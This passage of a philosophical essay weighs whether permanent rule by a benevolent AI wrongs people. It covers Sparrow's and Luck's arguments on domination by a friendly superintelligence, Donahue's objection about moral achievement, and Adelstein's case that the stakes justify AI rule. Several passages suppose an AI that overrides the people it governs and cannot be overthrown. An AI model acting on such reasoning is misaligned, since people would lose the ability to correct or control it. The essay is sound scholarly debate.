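Kant's premise is the weaker part of his argument, because few people now believe that nature intends anything for the human species. Without that belief, the third proposition only asserts that people should make their own way. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, objects to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, without appealing to nature's intentions. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when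 the ruler is an AI. His own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.

One way to reconstruct the reasoning behind this conclusion is:

1. It is valuable for a people, and not only for its members, to have a record of moral achievement.
2. A people achieves something morally only if the result depends on its own judgement and effort.
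3. Under AI rule, the AI makes the public decisions and would make the right ones whatever the people thought.
4. The people therefore gets no credit for just laws, although individuals may still get credit for what they do privately.
5. A form of government that leaves a people no adequate opportunity for moral achievement is flawed, even if all its decisions are correct.

Hundreds of thousands of British people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and many gave up sugar that enslaved people had grown. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. If a benevolent AI had ruled Britain, it would have abolished the trade without being asked. The law would have been the same, but the British people would have done nothing to bring it about. This argument differs from Mill's because it doesn't depend on self-government improving people's faculties. People ruled by the AI might be as wise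 and energetic as the petitioners and still have played no part in ending the trade.

The same example raises the most serious objection. Between the petitions and the ban, British ships carried hundreds of thousands more Africans into slavery. An AI would have saved them, and they would hardly have agreed that Britain's moral record justified the delay. Elster's argument also applies. The petitioners wanted to free the slaves, not to have a fine record, and a people that refused an AI's help so that it could take the credit would have acted shamefully.

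Donahue's defenders could reply that a people doesn't need an atrocity to achieve something. It might share water fairly in a drought, or take in refugees when it would be easier to turn them away. These are better examples because delay does less harm. But a people has a real opportunity to act well only if it is also free to act badly, and if it turned the refugees away, they would be the ones to suffer. The argument is therefore strongest where a people would mainly harm itself by failing.

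### One citizen's share

A citizen might also ask how much of any such achievement would be hers. Another reader of Adelstein's essay commented on Forethought's newsletter that in any large democracy, one person's ability to affect the government "approaches zero". The reader concluded that democracy is better than dictatorship mainly because it governs better, an advantage that might disappear once AIs do the governing. The philosopher David Estlund has a related doubt about the phrase "collective self-rule". Theorists have long hoped to show that proper democratic arrangements can keep people from being ruled against their will. Estlund thinks this hope is probably vain, although he denies that political rule must be a form of slavery.

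If a country's 50 million voters shared equally in an achievement, each would have one fifty-millionth of it. It would be odd to demand much sacrifice for so small a share, particularly if Adelstein is right about how many beings would benefit from AI rule. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he warns against taking the number too literally. He concludes that AI rule would benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised.

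But people don't usually divide shared achievements in this way. A singer in a choir of eighty doesn't think that she performed an eightieth of the concert. In 1967 about 91 per cent of Australian voters approved a change to the constitution that allowed Aboriginal people to be counted in the national population. No single vote was decisive, but everyone who voted yes could truthfully say that she was one of the people who made the change.

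This reply depends on the singer having sung. Football supporters also say "we won" when they have only watched, and people under an AI ruler might feel the same pride in its good works. Someone who votes once and forgets about it is only slightly closer to the singer than the supporter is. The reply is much stronger when applied to people who spent years persuading their neighbours.

Donahue could answer that he was talking about peoples, not individuals, so the size of one citizen's share doesn't matter. But then he would have to explain for whom the record is valuable. If it makes somebody's life better, the objection about tiny shares still applies. Otherwise, he has to hold that a people can lose something even when none of its members loses anything, which many philosophers would reject.

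His word "opportunity" suggests a better answer. People's shares in moral achievements are very unequal. Thomas Clarkson, who rode around England collecting evidence against the slave trade, had a far larger share than someone who signed one petition, and few people in 1785 would have predicted that he would do this. Most citizens of a self-governing country will never do anything comparable, but any of them might. Under a permanent AI ruler, someone like Clarkson could only bring his evidence to an AI that already had it.

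## Whether permanent tutelage is a harm apart from its results

Someone like Clarkson could be healthy, rich and happy under a permanent AI ruler and still feel that something was wrong. People who share that feeling often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that tutelage stunts people's faculties, which is bad for them. The second is that a ruler wrongs capable adults by treating them as minors. The third is that people who depend on a power they can't control are unfree, even if that power never hurts them.

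Suppose a forty-year-old woman's father still legally controls her money. If he has always handled it and she can't draw up a budget, her abilities are stunted. If she is an accountant and he makes her decisions anyway, he wrongs her even though her abilities are fine. If he signs whatever she gives him without offering an opinion, she makes every decision herself but still depends on him, because he could refuse to sign at any time.

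The claims also need different kinds of support. Whether tutelage stunts people is partly a question of fact. The evidence that it does is thin, and an AI ruler that kept juries and ran good schools might prevent the stunting altogether. The claim that tutelage wrongs people is Kant's complaint about paternal government, and it holds even if nobody's abilities get worse. The claim about dependence comes from an older tradition, republicanism, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

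### Whether people can be free under a friendly AI

People who think freedom means only that nobody stops you will see nothing wrong with the father who signs everything, but republican philosophers think his daughter is unfree. Philip Pettit, who has done most to explain their view, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to serve the other's interests as the other sees them. Because the capacity to interfere this way is enough, the father dominates his daughter even if he never refuses her. A tax also interferes with her, but it doesn't dominate her because she and her fellow citizens can challenge and repeal it.

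Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this definition to AI. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have responded by trying to ensure that AI will be friendly. Sparrow argues that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", so friendly AI wouldn't solve the problem.

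Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their good, but that would make it a benevolent dictator, and they would be free only as long as it let them be. It might ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but points out that a democratic government has to do more than listen. Citizens who aren't convinced can stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they couldn't expect to overthrow a superintelligence.

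Engineers might also guarantee that the AI never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom. He answers that the AI could still harm us if it did want to, so we would still be subject to its whims. People would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be genuinely intelligent. Locking in the AI's aims would also lock in any mistake its makers had made about people's interests.

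Pettit's "eyeball test" for domination asks whether people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow thinks people would fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would struggle to plan while worrying about how it might react. Both seem less likely under a benevolent AI ruler, since flattery wouldn't change its decisions and people would have no reason to fear it.

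Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this is a reason not to want one. He breaks Sparrow's argument into steps, roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody who is dominated is free, so people should want to avoid domination.
3. A superintelligent AI would dominate people even if it were friendly.
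4. So people should hope that no such AI ever exists.

Luck then replaces the AI with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God who might never intervene in the world. Such a God could interfere with anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. By the same reasoning, we should hope that God doesn't exist.

Some people do hope so, such as the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who compared life under God to life in a celestial North Korea. But many people would be glad if a good God existed, and Luck suggests that they can reject the first step. He thinks we should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a power that interferes only when it is right to do so. He also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the free republic he described.

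Luck imagines a future in which new technology has made people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. Only an AI that can act against human interests stops them. That AI dominates humanity, but most people would agree with Luck that this future is better than one in which the attacks go ahead.

This is convincing, but the AI is protecting the aliens, whereas a guardian decides for the ward's own good. The AI is also preventing an atrocity, and Luck says that preventing even an unjust harm isn't always worth the loss of freedom. He would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly. A benevolent AI ruler that sets every tax and tram route interferes far more than one that steps in to prevent an atrocity. Luck's argument is therefore a much better defence of an AI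 that stands guard over a self-governing people than of an AI that governs them.

He also mentions parents, whose power over their children nobody fully checks. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, explains that outsiders could remove this power only by watching families so closely that they would destroy the intimacy children need. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children. But parents' power is acceptable because children can't yet manage for themselves, and it ends when they can.

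Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Sparrow grants that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He would still consider their loss of freedom serious, while Luck thinks people should object to being dominated only when the domination is wrongful.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it relies on what the AI could do if it wanted to. By assumption, a benevolent AI ruler will never want to mistreat anyone. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and that this doesn't stop them from being agents. It is also hard to believe that a frail man is unfree merely because his devoted nurse could smother him if her character changed completely.

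The republican argument is stronger when it relies on whose judgement counts. Suppose again that 70 per cent of the people in the flooded city want a sea wall and the AI moves them inland. The AI has reasons for this and may be right about what is good for them, but nothing they think or say can make it stop. The republican complaint is then almost the same as Kant's, that someone else is making their decisions. So the claim about dependence adds little to the claim that tutelage wrongs people if the ruler is perfectly reliable, but it adds a great deal for any AI that people are likely to build, because nobody could be sure that its goodwill would last.

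### Four countries that are equally well off

People can find out which of the three claims they believe by comparing four imaginary countries. Everyone is equally healthy, safe, rich and happy, and the countries differ only in who governs them and whether people have developed their faculties. On the earlier scale, where governing takes an ability of 60, suppose that developed people have 85 and undeveloped people 62, so both can govern.

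The comparison is artificial, since a self-governing country of poor judges would need a lot of luck, such as oil and friendly neighbours, to live as well as people under a superintelligence. It assumes that luck so that results are equal on both sides.

| Country | Hedonist | Follower of Mill | Kantian | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ruled and developed | Joint best | Joint best | Best | Best |
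| Self-ruled and undeveloped | Joint best | Joint worst | Second | Second |
| AI-ruled and developed | Joint best | Joint best | Third or fourth | Joint worst |
| AI-ruled and undeveloped | Joint best | Joint worst | Third or fourth | Joint worst |

A hedonist thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. All four countries have the same amount of both, so a hedonist finds no harm in AI rule here.

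A follower of Mill who relies only on the developmental argument cares about people's faculties, not who governs, so good schools and plenty of practice would remove their whole objection to AI rule. Mill would have resisted this conclusion, because he doubted that a despot could keep an educated people quiet, and he disliked liberty that people have only because a ruler permits it. He might also have denied that the four countries could be equally happy, since he thought that developed people enjoy better pleasures. The comparison therefore has to assume that people in all four countries feel equally content.

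A Kantian ranks the two self-ruled countries first because their people make their own laws. Schooling doesn't remove the wrong of AI rule and may make it worse, since the AI has less justification for ruling people who are better able to govern themselves. A Kantian who cares most about people thinking for themselves will still prefer the developed AI-ruled country to the undeveloped one, but one who cares most about how badly the ruler wrongs its subjects might prefer the undeveloped one, unless the AI deliberately kept its people undeveloped.

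For a republican, the AI dominates people equally in both countries it rules. The undeveloped self-ruled country comes second because its citizens can challenge their government but may not notice when they ought to. Schooling would help them, but it wouldn't free anybody from the AI. Even the best schools also wouldn't answer Donahue's complaint that a people under AI has no moral achievements of its own.

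In a fifth country, people make every law, and the AI has never taken control but could at any moment. A Kantian would have little to object to, but a republican would say that the AI still dominates the people. Adelstein's bargain over the solar system would be like this if the AIs could cancel it.

### Whether someone can be harmed by never growing up

Anyone who thinks tutelage harms contented people must believe that something can be bad for a person who doesn't mind it. Nagel defends this view in *Death* (1970). He argues that a man whose friends betray him in secret and are polite to his face is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy, on Nagel's account, because being betrayed was already bad for them.

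Nagel's most relevant example is an intelligent man whose brain injury reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Most people would call this a severe misfortune for him, yet he doesn't mind it, and nobody pitied him when he was in the same condition at three months old. Nagel argues that we identify the person who suffers a misfortune by his history and possibilities, not only by his current state, so we pity the intelligent adult he was and could still have been.

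The example shows that someone can be content and still have been unlucky, but it doesn't establish that tutelage is a misfortune. The injured man has lost nearly everything, while people under a benevolent AI ruler keep their minds and their private lives. The comparison applies best to people who used to govern. A mayor who ran her city for twenty years before the AI replaced her has lost something she valued, even if she comes to enjoy retirement.

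Her granddaughter is a harder case. She has never governed, and neither has anyone around her, so she hasn't lost anything she once had. Nagel raises a similar difficulty when he writes that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a man if it were the natural condition of the human race. After two centuries of AI rule, having no say in public affairs might seem just as natural. But Nagel also doubts that what is normal matters. If we were all going to die in agony lasting six months, he argues, the fact that it was inevitable would not make it less unpleasant.

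McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* sets out a more precise standard by separating a creature's level of well-being from how well its life is going for a creature of its kind. A dog's well-being is low by human standards, but a healthy dog isn't unfortunate. Comparing a creature with the average for its species doesn't work, because nearly everyone was unfortunate in times when human life was generally nasty and short. McMahan therefore considers the Species Norm Account, on which a creature is unfortunate if its well-being is far below the higher levels that the normal capacities of its species make possible.

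The granddaughter has normal human capacities, and people with those capacities can govern themselves. Having no say might therefore be a misfortune for her even though everyone shares it. Most people in 1400 were missing something because they couldn't read, though few villagers can have felt the lack. This reasoning works only if governing is good for the person who does it. By assumption the granddaughter is as happy as she would be in a self-governing country, so her well-being can be lower only if it includes more than happiness. McMahan thinks that exercising a higher capacity or skill is sometimes a good in itself. Someone who denies that governing is such a good can accept the Species Norm Account and still say that the granddaughter has missed nothing.

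She would probably never have been born if people had kept control, because two generations of AI rule would affect who met whom and when they had children. An act that causes someone to exist doesn't make her worse off if her life is no worse than no life at all, and McMahan makes a similar point about disabilities. The decision to install the AI therefore didn't harm her. If anything harms her, it is the AI's continuing refusal to hand over power during her lifetime, since she could govern if it stopped refusing. Nagel asks how real a possibility must be before missing out on it counts as a misfortune. Her chance to govern is very real unless public affairs have become too hard for any human.

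### Whether childhood is bad for children

If being a ward isn't bad for children, it is less clear why it would be bad for adults. Gheaus describes a deficiency view of childhood, on which it is worse to be a child than an adult, and attributes it to Sarah Hannan. Hannan argues that adults often frustrate children's desires and plans, and that children's good fortune is fragile because it can depend on whether their carer has a bad day. Tomlin, in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, argues that children are worse off than adults if we measure their well-being by the same standards.

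On the other view, childhood has its own goods. Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, defends the value of childhood on the grounds that children are more curious and imaginative than most adults and enjoy experimenting for its own sake. She discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Samantha Brennan, who asks whether we would give children a pill that made them grow up at once. We should give it to them if childhood were only a preparation for adulthood.

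An extreme version of this view implies that it could be good for someone to remain a child forever. Gheaus prefers a more moderate version. She thinks the best life may include both childlike creativity and an adult's ability to complete complex projects, and since nobody can fully have both at once, it is good to go through both stages.

Giving up elections won't make a citizen who spends 150 hours of her life on them much more carefree, though supporters of AI rule might hope that it would let adults be as carefree as children. Gheaus reports the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's worry that voting responsibly would cut into children's time for play. But the special goods of childhood that Gheaus describes come from children's developing brains and their free time, not from having someone else in charge, and adults under an AI would have only the free time.

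The gloomier view of childhood doesn't transfer easily to AI rule either. Gheaus quotes the philosopher Loren Lomasky, who thought that remaining a child for life would be "a personal misfortune of the utmost gravity". He was describing someone who never learns to form aims and act on them. People under a benevolent AI ruler still do both in their careers, marriages and choirs. Hannan's point about fragile good fortune doesn't apply to a guardian whose care never lapses. Her point about frustrated plans does apply, but only to public plans such as the sea wall. People under this ruler are minors in only one part of their lives, and if that is a misfortune, it is much milder than lifelong childhood.

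### The case that only results matter

Adelstein is inclined to think that having a democratic say is valuable only for the decisions it produces. If he is right, permanent tutelage does no harm apart from its results. He also doubts that people have an inalienable right to decide matters they barely understand when huge numbers of others will be affected.

The best version of this argument treats a vote as power over other people. A woman who votes on a sea wall exercises a small amount of power over everyone else in the city. Most people think that power over others needs a justification, and nobody lets a surgeon operate for the sake of the surgeon's own dignity or development. If votes need the same kind of justification, people who lose their votes to a better decision-maker were not entitled to keep them.

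A Kantian can reply that the AI's power over the woman needs a justification too, and that the AI has far more power over her than she ever had over her neighbours. Supporters of AI rule will answer that its good results justify that power. The remaining disagreement is about whether good results are enough.

Supporters can also try to explain why so many people feel that they aren't. Every human guardian has been fallible, and many have been greedy or cruel. People have therefore learned to distrust guardians, and may keep distrusting one even when told to assume it is perfect. Most people would hesitate to drink apple juice from a brand-new, sterile bedpan, even if they knew the juice was safe. Someone who prefers the self-ruled countries in the comparison may likewise be unable to stop worrying that the AI will turn nasty.

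This suspicion is a good reason to be less confident about the Kantian and republican rankings. It can't explain every objection to guardians, though, because people also object to guardians who are kind and right. If a wise and loving mother chose her grown son's job for him, he could admit that she chose better than he would have and still resent it, and a leftover fear of bad mothers wouldn't explain his resentment. But a job is mainly his own business, so the example supports private freedom more clearly than it supports a share in government.

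### How much a say is worth

Even people who believe in a harm apart from results have to decide how serious it is. Adelstein argues that the stakes are so high that it hardly matters:

1. AI rule would, in expectation, greatly benefit at least billions of beings, mostly digital minds, for every human who lost a say.
2. It is worth taking away one person's say to benefit billions of others.
3. So AI rule is worth it even if losing a say is a real harm.

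He supports the second premise by imagining that taking away one person's vote would have prevented a war that wiped out a continent. Hardly anyone would insist on keeping the vote in that case. But anyone who accepts the argument is committed to more than this.

Adelstein suggests that a good future could fill space with happy digital minds, so many of the billions might exist only because someone created them. People who count their creation as a benefit have to think that creating happy beings is good in itself, or good for those beings. Nagel, by contrast, says that Beethoven's childlessness was no misfortune for the children he might have had. Someone who agrees with Nagel may want to count only minds that would exist anyway, such as those that humans might mistreat, though there could still be a great many of them.

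The same reasoning would justify taking far more than a vote. If one person's say counts for almost nothing against the interests of billions, so does her choice of career. An AI that could help a million minds by closing her bakery would then have to close it. A benevolent AI ruler leaves private life largely free, but someone who relies only on the size of the stakes has no firm reason to want that freedom protected.

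The argument supports AI control of distant galaxies much better than it supports AI rule on Earth. Adelstein thinks nearly all the possible value lies in space, and his bargain would let humans keep the solar system. If that bargain can work, people could get most of the benefit without becoming wards at home. The stakes would justify ruling them only if their actions there endangered everyone else, for example by building a weapon that could threaten other worlds.

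Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the opposite position, that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and places everyone under something like a conservatorship, an American form of adult guardianship. He supports his position with the idea of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people were the happiest in the world. Krook expects modern readers to see that happiness could not make up for their captivity.

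Fitzhugh wasn't telling the truth, though slavery would have been wrong even if he had been. Krook himself quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. If so, losing autonomy would make people less happy, and the harm would no longer be separate from its results. Enslaved people also had no control over their work, families or bodies, so we can learn little from their example about people who have lost only their say in public decisions.

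Krook claims that nothing could compensate people for losing control to an AI. Taken literally, this would commit him to refusing a month of AI rule that saved a billion people from an epidemic. He could reply that he means a lasting loss of control over one's whole life, since his imagined AI also chooses people's dinners, jobs and partners. That claim is much more believable, but a benevolent AI ruler doesn't control people's whole lives. Krook also writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over because people would make worse decisions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing could compensate them.

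Most people probably value self-government a great deal but would give it up if life under an AI were sufficiently better. One way to judge how much better it would have to be is to imagine AI-ruled countries becoming gradually better off until one would rather live there. Suppose a self-governing country of ten million people has 1,000 more deaths a year than it would under an AI. This adds one in 10,000 to the average person's yearly risk of dying, which is roughly the risk Americans run from road traffic. A person could reasonably accept that in return for a share in governing, although some of those who died would never have agreed to it. If the difference were a million deaths a year, or one person in ten, almost nobody would accept it. A Kantian could then agree that the AI should take over, but still insist that it give power back once people could govern without losses on that scale.
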